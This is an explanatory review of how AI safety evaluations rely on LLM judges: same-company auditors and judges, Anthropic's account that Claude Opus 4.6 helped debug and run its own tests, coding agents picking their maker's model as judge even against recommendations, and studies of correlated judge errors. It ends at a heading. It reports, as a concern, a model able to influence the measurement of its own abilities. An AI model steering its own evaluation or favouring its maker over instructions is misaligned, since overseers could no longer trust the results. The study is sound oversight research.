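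Three papers from 2026 used Petri with different judges. *Alignment Forecasting* used GPT-5.5, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and *When No Benchmark Exists* used models that the researchers ran themselves. The judges in that last paper could reliably tell ordinary models from versions with the safety behaviour removed, so a group that only needs coarse comparisons may not need a hosted judge.

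In each of these papers, the same model was both auditor and judge. This seems like bad practice, because a model that doesn't recognise some kind of harm is presumably less likely to invent a situation that brings it out, and less likely to notice it in the transcript. Using a different model for one of the roles would give some chance of catching it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran and scored 1,500 conversations with each of five versions of GPT-4.1, so the auditor, judge and target all came from one company. The five versions' average scores ranged from 2.82 to 3.04 on a ten-point scale, so even slight leniency towards one of them could change their order.

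Other researchers try to use a judge from a company whose models they aren't testing. This is hard because few companies supply judges, and it gets harder as a study covers more of them. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and chose Claude as the judge because Anthropic had made none of them. As a further check, GPT-4o rescored 250 answers, spread evenly over the five models. But GPT-4o was one of the five, so about 50 of those answers were its own.

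A few projects avoid relying on one hosted judge. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models go along with research misconduct, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judge the same 21,600 responses, and three people labelled about 1,000 of them. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to return a usable verdict on 979 responses and GPT-5.5 on 108, so using either judge alone would have left gaps. *aipsy-judge* (2026) introduces a judge of psychological safety built on Google's open-weight Gemma 4. It is the default judge when people run the accompanying benchmark, aipsy-bench, offline.

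Old judge models also stay in use for years. In August 2026, *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) still used gpt-4-0613, a snapshot of GPT-4 from June 2023.

The table lists judges from ten benchmarks, datasets and audits. Its last column covers the judge's name as researchers give it when they describe the judging. Some may record the exact version elsewhere, such as in their code.

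| Benchmark, dataset or audit | Judge | Version |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (2024) | Llama 2 13B, retrained as a judge | Open weights |
| StrongREJECT (2024) | GPT-4o-mini with a rubric, or a small judge trained on labels made with that rubric | No date for the first, open weights for the second |
| Olmo 3 Instruct preference pairs (2025) | GPT-4.1, for about half of the pairs | No date |
| Petri 2.0, in *When No Benchmark Exists* (May 2026) | Models run by the researchers | Open weights |
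| *SciIntBench* (May 2026) | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | No dates |
| Petri, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No date |
| *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (August 2026) | Claude, with GPT-4o rescoring a sample | No dates |
| *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (August 2026) | gpt-4-0613 | Dated snapshot |
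| aipsy-bench, run offline (August 2026) | aipsy-judge-1.0, built on Gemma 4 | Open weights |
| Petri, in *Alignment Forecasting* (September 2026) | GPT-5.5 | No date |

These ten aren't a random sample, so the proportions mean little. But the ten show the same pattern as the healthcare studies. Six involve an OpenAI model, though together they use five different ones. Three involve Anthropic models, and four rely on or offer a judge that anyone can keep a copy of.

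Only one hosted judge in the table has a date in its name. An undated name can still refer to a single version if the developer keeps it tied to that version, but readers have to trust that the developer has done so.

### Inside the companies

AI companies also rely on judge models, often their own, and outsiders learn of this mainly when the companies disclose it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) for the model acknowledges that "the evaluation process itself increasingly relies on our models". Staff short of time had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic noted that a misaligned model could use such access to influence the measurement of its own abilities.

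Anthropic didn't think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it considered models trained by its current methods unlikely to have coherent dangerous goals and because it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is partly circular, since Anthropic relied in part on tests that the model had helped to repair. But the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs also tested the model, and Anthropic studied its internal workings and its behaviour in real use.

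*Claude Opus 4.6*, Thezvi's long review of the system card, quotes at length from criticism by Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst. Wildeford credited Anthropic for publishing so much detail, but wrote that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight" and called for independent evaluators with real authority. Wildeford also complained that the outside testers had too little time to do meaningful work, which weakens the best answer to the charge that the evaluation is circular. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, didn't expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous, but described Anthropic as marking its own homework. Ó hÉigeartaigh added that critics shouldn't punish only the most transparent company.

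Thezvi makes the strongest claim, that most of the system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. Anthropic admits only to using Claude to repair and run the tests, and a person can check a repaired test more easily than thousands of verdicts. Thezvi also wrote that OpenAI had done the same with GPT-5.3-Codex, so the practice is unlikely to be unique to one company.

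A company that judges its models with its own models shares a judge with other groups only if they use that judge too, as outsiders do with Claude in the Petri audits. If Claude models have a common blind spot, an outside audit that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge could miss the same problem that Anthropic missed, and the two results would look like independent confirmation.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three rival Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Distillation means training one model on another's output, and Anthropic's terms forbade this use. Most of the traffic was about coding and reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's traffic also included grading tasks with rubrics "that made Claude function as a reward model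 for reinforcement learning".

Anthropic counted over 150,000 exchanges with DeepSeek, including grading tasks, requests for reasoning, and requests for politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions. It didn't say how many were grading tasks, or which DeepSeek model learned from the grades. GPT-4.1 judged about 125,000 pairs for Olmo 3, so even a third of DeepSeek's exchanges would have been a useful amount of grading. Anthropic says it traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek through metadata, the technical details sent with each request. This is only Anthropic's account, and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and used the episode to argue for export controls.

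If the account is right, reviews of published papers understate the concentration, because no survey of methods sections would have found Claude among DeepSeek's reward sources. Other developers could also depend on Claude without knowing it. DeepSeek R1 wrote safety answers for Olmo 3, and a later DeepSeek model that had learned from Claude's grades could do similar work for another developer's model.

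### When a coding agent picks the judge

Concentration can also grow without anyone deciding on it. Many developers now ask a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software, to build their evaluations, and if they don't name a judge, the agent has to choose one. Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, noticed this after using Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, to build a "council" of five models for a class. The agent made Claude the chairman.

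Hall's *The Quiet Bundling* (2026) describes the experiments that followed. Hall's team gave two agents, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 Codex in OpenAI's Codex tool, 30 invented scenarios in which somebody needed an evaluation system. The subjects included election certification, clinical trials and AI safety review. In half, the agent appointed one model to a position of authority, and in the rest it assigned a judge to each of four outputs, written by Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok.

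Each scenario came in four conditions:

- The agent could name any model it liked.
- It received a list of four candidates.
- It received the list and a statement that a recent benchmark had found its main rival the most reliable.
- It received the list and a similar recommendation of Gemini.

Repeating each combination five times gives 2 × 30 × 4 × 5 = 1,200 runs. An agent that picked at random from the list would choose its own maker's model 25% of the time.

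When given a free choice, Codex and Claude Code nearly always chose their own maker's model as the judge. Codex was more flexible when it had a list, and it generally followed a recommendation. Claude Code chose Claude 92% of the time even when the prompt recommended the rival.

Claude Code wraps the model in standing instructions and descriptions of its skills. The researchers also sent the same requests to the same Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's programming interface (API), without that wrapping. With a prompt that recommended a rival, it appointed Claude only 7% of the time. The tendency to choose Claude despite such a recommendation therefore seems to come mostly from the product, and a company could presumably change it by editing the instructions. The 7% doesn't show how often the model would choose Claude without the recommendation.

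A related experiment suggests how the wrapping influences an agent's choices. The team gave the agents 25 programming tasks that needed an AI model and recorded whose software they used. When the prompt described OpenAI's software as better, with invented performance figures, Claude Code still chose Anthropic's 88% of the time, compared with 16% through the API. In one recorded chain of reasoning, the model mentioned the prompt's figures but also cited a skill in its instructions for working with Anthropic's software, and chose Anthropic's. Hall has no such record for the choice of judges, so applying this explanation to judges is a plausible guess.

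In a third experiment, the two agents reviewed 25 pieces of code with randomly assigned labels, and neither gave meaningfully better marks to code attributed to its own maker. This only tests their reaction to labels, so a judge might still favour its own unlabelled writing.

The effect on the concentration of judges depends on how many developers let an agent choose the judge, which Hall's team didn't measure. Developers who care which judge they use can name it in the request. But a developer who leaves the choice to the most popular coding agent will probably get a judge from the same company as others who do the same. The agent will also have written the evaluation code.

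## Whether different models make the same mistakes

A second judge model is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Researchers have measured shared mistakes quite thoroughly on exam questions, which have an answer key, but much less on safety judgments.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Two accurate models will often give the same answer even if their mistakes are unrelated, so counting how often they agree mostly measures their accuracy. If two such models are each right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions, so they will agree on at least that many. If each is right half the time, both will be right on only 25%.

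Goel and colleagues introduced Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, to allow for this. It compares the agreement they observe with the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A CAPA of 1 means the models always agree, 0 means they agree only as often as unrelated models would, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

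Unrelated models can agree in two ways. Both can be right, or both can be wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option. If their accuracies are a1 and a2 and each question has n options, then

chance agreement = a1 × a2 + (1 − a1) × (1 − a2) / (n − 1)

Two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions would give the same answer by chance with probability 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If they actually give the same answer 78% of the time, their CAPA is (0.78 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.37.

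The two models could reach 78% agreement by both being right on 70% of the questions and giving the same wrong answer on another 8%, which is six times as many shared wrong answers as chance would produce. Two models that are each 95% accurate and agree 91% of the time have higher raw agreement, but a CAPA of only about 0.07.

The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model assigns to every option instead of its final choice. It can therefore detect that two models that split 51–49 and 49–51 between two options assign nearly identical probabilities, even though they choose differently. If a hosted model's probabilities aren't available, researchers can assign a probability of 1 to the option it chose, as in the example above. With only two options, such as "safe" and "unsafe", two wrong models always give the same answer, so this simpler form only measures whether they are wrong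 on the same items.

CAPA assumes that a model that answers wrongly is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options, which is rarely true of exam questions. If one wrong option is especially plausible, unrelated models will choose it and CAPA will count their agreement as similarity. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead estimates chance agreement for each pair of models from the answers of all the other models in the sample. The problem of unequally plausible options is close to Jo, Garg and Raghavan's objection about question difficulty, and it applies to most of the figures below.

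### Judges give higher scores to models that err as they do

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges score models similar to themselves more generously. They used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam in 14 subjects, choosing only questions that still make sense without the answer options. Each of 39 models answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once as free text. The multiple-choice answers gave each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. Nine open-weight judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

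All nine judge models gave higher scores to models that were more like them. The correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains much of this, since accurate models will resemble an accurate judge. After controlling for the model's accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65 and still statistically significant for every judge.

The effect can reverse the ranking of two models. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative, Qwen2.5 7B, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, Llama 3.1 70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41%.

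A judge without an answer key has to rely on what it would have answered, so it will tend to accept mistakes it would also have made. This probably explains most of the effect, although judges may also favour their own writing. The evidence is only correlational, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to a judge without also making it worse. The correlation was lowest (0.35) for Llama 3.3 70B and highest (0.65) for some of the smaller judges, so it could be even lower for today's much stronger models.

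Similarity also matters when one model labels another's training data. In weak-to-strong generalization, a set-up that Burns and colleagues introduced, researchers train a small model on correct labels and then train a larger model on the small model's labels. Goel and colleagues did this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. On average, the larger model started at 75.1% accuracy, below the small model's 79.2%, and reached 82.5% after training. It improved more on tasks where the two models had been less alike. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in the two models' accuracy.

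They suggest that the larger model learns information that only its supervisor had. To check, they looked at test questions that the supervisor got right but the larger model got wrong even when trained on correct labels. When trained on the supervisor's labels instead, the larger model got 42.2% of these right, compared with around 12% of the questions that both the supervisor and the model trained on correct labels got wrong. A team that takes its labels from a model very similar to its own may therefore lose some of the benefit of the supervisor's different knowledge.

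"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate groups had higher CAPA, a measure of how similar models' mistakes are after adjusting for accuracy. Question difficulty didn't seem to explain this, because similarity rose only slightly on the hardest questions. One alternative measure, which compares the models' full probability distributions, showed no clear trend with accuracy.

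Some of the similarity seems to come from post-training. The CAPA between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which come from different developers, rose from about 0.04 before instruction tuning (training on example requests and answers) to 0.17 after it. Goel and colleagues suspect that developers tune their models on similar data. That would be unsurprising, since many developers get their training examples from the same few data generators.

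### The same pattern across 350 models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues, uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. The measure excludes questions that both got right, so accuracy can't inflate it directly.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both err | If they guessed among the wrong options |
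|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

When both models in a pair were wrong, nearly every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than guessing would produce. The oddest pair was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which both got about 22% of all the Helm questions wrong and chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Anyone who used one to check the other would have learned almost nothing, and couldn't have predicted this from the companies' names.

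The researchers then looked at what makes two models choose the same wrong answer more often. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the rate by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer raised it by only 2.2 points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate was about 13.5 points higher on Helm and about 5 points higher on Hugging Face.

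So the best models from different companies may be poor checks on each other, but some of their shared mistakes may come from the questions themselves. A very accurate model gets only the hardest questions wrong, and those may have one nearly right option that different models could all choose. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that neither their measure nor CAPA accounts for this.

They also tested the effect on judging, using one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. A model's score is then just its raw agreement with the judge, and the error in that score is

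judged accuracy − true accuracy = (share where both give the same wrong answer) − (share where the model is right and the judge is wrong)

Suppose the judge is 80% accurate and the model is 60% accurate. They give the same wrong answer on 12% of questions, and the model is right where the judge is wrong on 5%. The model's answers then match the judge's on 67% of questions, so it scores seven points too high. A perfect model would score 80%, twenty points too low. For every judge they tried, Kim and colleagues found that weaker models scored too high, especially if they came from the same company as the judge, and stronger models scored too low. A judge that is a few years old will therefore tend to understate progress, at least on questions with a right answer.

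A third test used 20 models to rate how well job applicants' résumés fitted 30 vacancies. The models' deviations from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, even between models from different companies. In simulated hiring, employers did best when each used one of the companies' latest models, although these were more alike than randomly chosen models. Accuracy mattered more than variety there, as people who want one good judge for everyone would expect, but employers did worst when they all used the same model.

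### Newer models

The newest models in both studies date from late 2024, so all the evidence above about similarity, including the trend with capability, comes from models well behind the current ones. Work from 2026 mostly supports the same conclusions, though nearly all of it concerns general tasks.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measures how often 67 frontier models all fail on the same question. On open-ended mathematics, code and science questions, this happened 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. On multiple-choice questions it almost never happened, even when the scientific content was the same. With only a few options, at least one model will usually pick the right one, perhaps by luck. Goel and Kim both relied on multiple-choice questions to measure similarity, so they may have understated how often all models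 fail together on open-ended work.

Two studies of numerical answers found high correlations between different models' errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated quantities that people can only guess at roughly. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 with methods that give less weight to extreme values. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o (a 2024 model), Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual figure for human forecasters. I would be cautious about the forecasting result, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

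Current models do differ, though. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks by fidelity deviation, where higher is worse. One group of models had nearly the same pattern of deviations, with an average correlation of 0.90. But on the five questions that best separated the models, that group's deviation was above 80%, while the better models stayed below 30%.

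*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) is closer to how judges are used in practice, comparing ordinary language models with purpose-built "decision models" at scoring work against a rubric. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels, as they would if they shared errors. The language models also made nearly all the errors that one of the decision models made confidently. The cause is unclear. The judges may have similar training, or they may all read the rubric literally while the human raters follow unwritten conventions. In the second case, some of the "errors" would be due to the rubric rather than the judges.

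Even when two judges do differ, the gain may be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether claims were true. If the two models accept shares p1 and p2 of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the share that both accept is

p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1 × (1 − p1)) × √(p2 × (1 − p2))

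The first term is the share expected if errors were unrelated, and the second is the increase due to correlation. Using models from different families cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If two judges each accept 10% of false claims, that reduction would lower the share both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one judge with one that accepts only 5% of false claims would instead lower the share to 2.9%.

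The measured gain was about as small. Two models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. These figures come from probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. A different type of probe gave 8.4% and 8.9%, so the advantage of using different families disappeared. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a group choosing a second judge would do better to test particular pairs than to choose by company.

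### Do safety judges share a policy?

Different models' safety verdicts could be more or less alike than their exam answers. Companies deliberately train their models on what counts as harmful, and their policies might be much the same or quite different.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three specialist safety models. The main task was to classify users' prompts in five languages as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Removing the policy from the judges' instructions changed their average accuracy by at most two percentage points. Apparently, the judges' default criteria were already close to the written policy.

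The researchers then changed the rules. One version counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a request for self-harm resources. On the multilingual prompts, the judges should have changed over 15% of their verdicts but changed only about 5%.

The judges could follow the new rules better than this suggests. When the researchers kept the rules but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with 1 and 2, the judges became more than twice as responsive to changes in the rules. The difficulty seems to come from what the models have learned to associate with the word "unsafe".

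Two groups that use the same model as a judge but write their own instructions may get more similar judgments than they realise, because the model may apply something close to its maker's policy whatever instructions they write. Judges from different companies may also have similar policies. Alloula and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others helped develop a common list of 13 types of hazard. But judges with similar policies may not fail on the same prompts, and the researchers don't report how often these judges did.

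Models with similar training cut-offs will all lack knowledge of slang that appeared later, but this shared gap is easy to fix. On 194 prompts that used terms or events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the new term raised the judges' average F1 score, which penalizes both missed harms and false alarms, by 0.06. Irrelevant explanations did not noticeably hurt performance.

### Frequent disagreement on safety

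Other results seem to show instead that safety judges have little in common. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) had six judges answer six yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it was safe and whether it gave enough warnings. 300 of the prompts asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. Another 56 concerned violence, crime and similar harms. The researchers also translated everything from English into five other languages.

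They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Unlike CAPA, it estimates chance from how often the judges use each label, so it needs no correct answers. On whether a response was safe, the results were:

| Prompts | Raw agreement, across six languages | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated advice and decisions | 74–79% | −0.04 to −0.01 |
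| Violence and similar harms | 90–92% | 0.42 to 0.61 |

The judges agreed well beyond chance about violence but not about regulated advice. (The French and Farsi figures for advice are identical on all six questions, which looks like a copying mistake, but it doesn't affect the ranges.)

Alpha can be near zero even if five of six judges agree completely. Suppose five judges pass every response and the sixth fails three-quarters of them. Raw agreement would be 75%, but with so many "safe" labels, chance agreement would be 78%, so alpha would be slightly below zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 differed from the other judges by rating most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a model shouldn't give such advice at all. If Haiku is right, the other five are all making the same mistake. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so their results can't show which judges are right.

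In a sample of its verdicts on English and Hindi responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at detecting what a response contained than what it left out. For example, it often failed to detect missing warnings. If other judges have the same weakness, they will miss many of the same problems in financial or medical advice, where the harm often comes from an omission.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) also found moderate disagreement among judges, this time over whether jailbreaks had succeeded. Every pair's verdicts were positively correlated, but the judges differed on many individual answers.

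The most reassuring evidence comes from *Chain of Risk* (2026), in which Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash 3 and three people rated the severity of harm in 80 samples. If the two judges shared large errors, they should have agreed with each other more than with people, as the rubric judges did. On the models' reasoning, the correlation was 0.78 between the two judges, 0.80 between judges and people, and 0.74 between people. This is a good result for ordinary cases, but 80 samples are far too few to reveal a rare shared error.

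### Shared failures on agents' actions

Safety testing increasingly examines models' actions as agents, so it matters whether judges can follow a series of actions. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ordinary business tasks. Five models planned which software tools to call, in what order and with what inputs. Six judges, from a 20-billion-parameter open-weight model to GPT-5.4, scored the plans, and the researchers compared the judges' scores with those of a fixed program given the correct sequence.

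On hard tasks, judges of all sizes performed similarly when they had no correct answer to consult. Verma and colleagues report 77–82% alignment with the program for all six judges. Their detailed results range from 69% to 85% depending on which model wrote the plans, but the judges were within about four points of each other on any one model's plans.

Averaging all six judges gave 79.5%, no improvement on the best single judge's 79.8%, which suggests that the judges made the same errors. The researchers call this "correlated, structural failure". Their similar individual scores don't prove it, since each judge could have been wrong about different plans.

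Some of the failure came from the experiment itself. The instructions told judges to give full marks by default when they had no correct answer. Changing the default to half marks raised alignment by 4.1 and 5.6 points on plans from the two weakest models, but by a point or less on plans from the others. The program was also too strict in places, penalising harmless extra inputs that a human checker accepted, so all sensible judges would have been counted as wrong on those inputs.

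### How judges can disagree often and still miss the same things

Suppose that judge K in the invented case shares J's fault after all and passes harmful stories. Suppose also that each judge is oversensitive in its own way and wrongly flags 80 safe answers, with no overlap between the two sets. Their verdicts on one chatbot's 1,000 answers would be:

| Answers | Number | J | K |
|---|---|---|---|
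| Openly harmful | 10 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmful stories | 50 | Safe | Safe |
| Safe answers that J dislikes | 80 | Unsafe | Safe |
| Safe answers that K dislikes | 80 | Safe | Unsafe |
| Other safe answers | 780 | Safe | Safe |

J and K miss the same 50 of the 60 harmful answers, but they disagree on 160 answers. Cohen's kappa, a two-judge measure related to Krippendorff's alpha, is about 0.02, so a researcher who checked only kappa would conclude that the judges were almost unrelated and made a good pair. CAPA captures this overlap better because it accounts for which verdicts are correct, but it is only about 0.29, lower than in the exam example.

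All of these measures average over every answer, and most answers are safe, so disagreements about borderline cases can easily outnumber shared failures on dangerous ones. The models could therefore share serious blind spots despite the low agreement that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found on regulated advice.

Gorbett and colleagues find some shared errors without human labels by asking each model about a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, both are wrong about the false one. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. J and K would probably pass this kind of check on the stories, since a judge that rates a story as safe will usually deny that it is unsafe.

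To find that kind of fault, researchers need to take answers that people have confirmed are harmful, sort them by type, and count how many of each type all the judges pass. Alloula and colleagues have human labels and the verdicts of 13 judges on the same prompts, so they could presumably do this without collecting new data.

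## Whether panels or statistical correction restore independence

A team that can't find a judge without blind spots might let several imperfect judges vote, or keep one judge and correct its scores with human labels. Both methods help, but usually by less than their supporters expect.

### What voting achieves when errors are independent

The usual argument for voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that an odd number of voters answer a yes-or-no question, that each is right with the same probability p, above one half, and that their errors are independent. The majority is then right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If p is 0.8, the majority of three voters is right 90% of the time, and the majority of nine is right 98% of the time.

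Judges are independent if, given the right answer, an error by one doesn't change the probability that the others are wrong. If nine judges are each right 80% of the time and always make the same mistakes, their majority is also right 80% of the time. Real models fall somewhere between independence and making identical mistakes.

The theorem also implies that if p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If nine judges each independently pass 60% of harmful stories, their majority will pass 73%. Judges that are right on 95% of a benchmark can still be wrong more often than right on one type of prompt, and on that type a panel will do worse than a single judge even if its members' errors are independent.

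Early evidence for panels of judge models was encouraging. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a panel of three cheaper models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). The judges checked whether answers to factual questions contained a reference answer, and the researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure the judges' agreement with people.

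| Question set | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The panel also cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4, which was a good reason to use it in 2024. But the panel was hardly better than its own best member. GPT-4 did poorly partly because of the prompt. When Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725.

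### How many independent judges a panel is worth

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as a given panel. In its derivation, a judge's error on an item is 1 if the judge is wrong and 0 if it is right. These errors are assumed to have the same variance, σ², for every judge and an average correlation of r between pairs of judges.

1. The variance of the sum of k judges' errors is kσ² from the judges themselves, plus k(k − 1)rσ² from the pairs.
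2. Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average: σ² × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.
3. The average of n independent judges would have a variance of σ² / n.
4. Setting the two equal gives n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

A panel of k judges is equivalent to k independent judges if r is 0 and to a single judge if r is 1. For any r above 0, the effective number of judges, n, cannot exceed 1/r, however many judges a team adds.

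Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula, which comes from survey statistics, to nine models from seven families. They included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On the main dataset, the average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent judges. The ceiling is 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Five of the nine were already worth 1.96 on average, so the last four added very little.

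The task was natural language inference, a general test of reading. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it chooses between two hypotheses. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The judges also compared 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test in which one response in each pair is known to be better.

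Kohli then estimated how accurate the panel would have been if its judges' errors had been independent. The simulation drew each judge's vote separately, but kept each judge's pattern of errors, such as confusing "neutral" with "contradiction", and allowed for people disagreeing more about some items than others.

| Test | Effective number of judges | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent |
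|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the three inference datasets, the panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the prediction for independent judges. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Rewording the prompt or adding randomness to the answers barely changed the effective number. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

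Choosing judges from different companies didn't ensure independent errors either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any pair, with a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 between the two OpenAI models. The least similar pair was Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, at 0.16. By the formula, Claude and Gemini are worth 1.25 independent judges, while Gemini and Scout are worth 1.72, slightly more than an average panel of three. A high effective number of judges doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the formula doesn't account for how often each judge is wrong.

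Comparing panels with the best single judge is a little unfair to panels, because a team can't know which judge is best until it has marked the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI, but on MNLI it scored 68.3%, below the panel's 72.0% and close to the average judge's 67.5%. A panel therefore offers some protection to a team that can't tell which judge to trust. A team with a few hundred good labels could probably find the best judge and use it instead.

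Kohli also tested other ways of combining the judges' votes. One method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, and another gives more weight to judges that have been accurate on labelled items. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and the prediction for independent judges on any test. A third method, which set the weights using the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

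### How many of the errors are real

The three inference datasets come from ChaosNLI, a collection built to study human disagreement, and Kohli deliberately included as many items with high disagreement as with low. Some of the judges' "errors" are therefore minority opinions. On 22 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, fewer than half of the human annotators had chosen the "correct" label. The judges called about half of the 51 items contradictions when people did not, so they may have used a broader definition of "contradiction".

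This probably inflates the 22-point shortfall on MNLI. It doesn't account for the low effective number, which was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. The effective number was lowest on RewardBench, where the right answers didn't depend on a vote.

Item difficulty is harder to rule out as a cause of the shortfall because Kohli's simulation measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and some items may be easy for people but hard for every model. With items grouped more finely by human disagreement, difficulty explained 13% to 34% of the shortfall, depending on the dataset.

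For comparison, Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing from the hundred labels on each item. These panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the models. But the method favours people, because it treats the answer most of them chose as correct. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, any model that reads it properly is marked wrong.

### Methods that make use of the correlations

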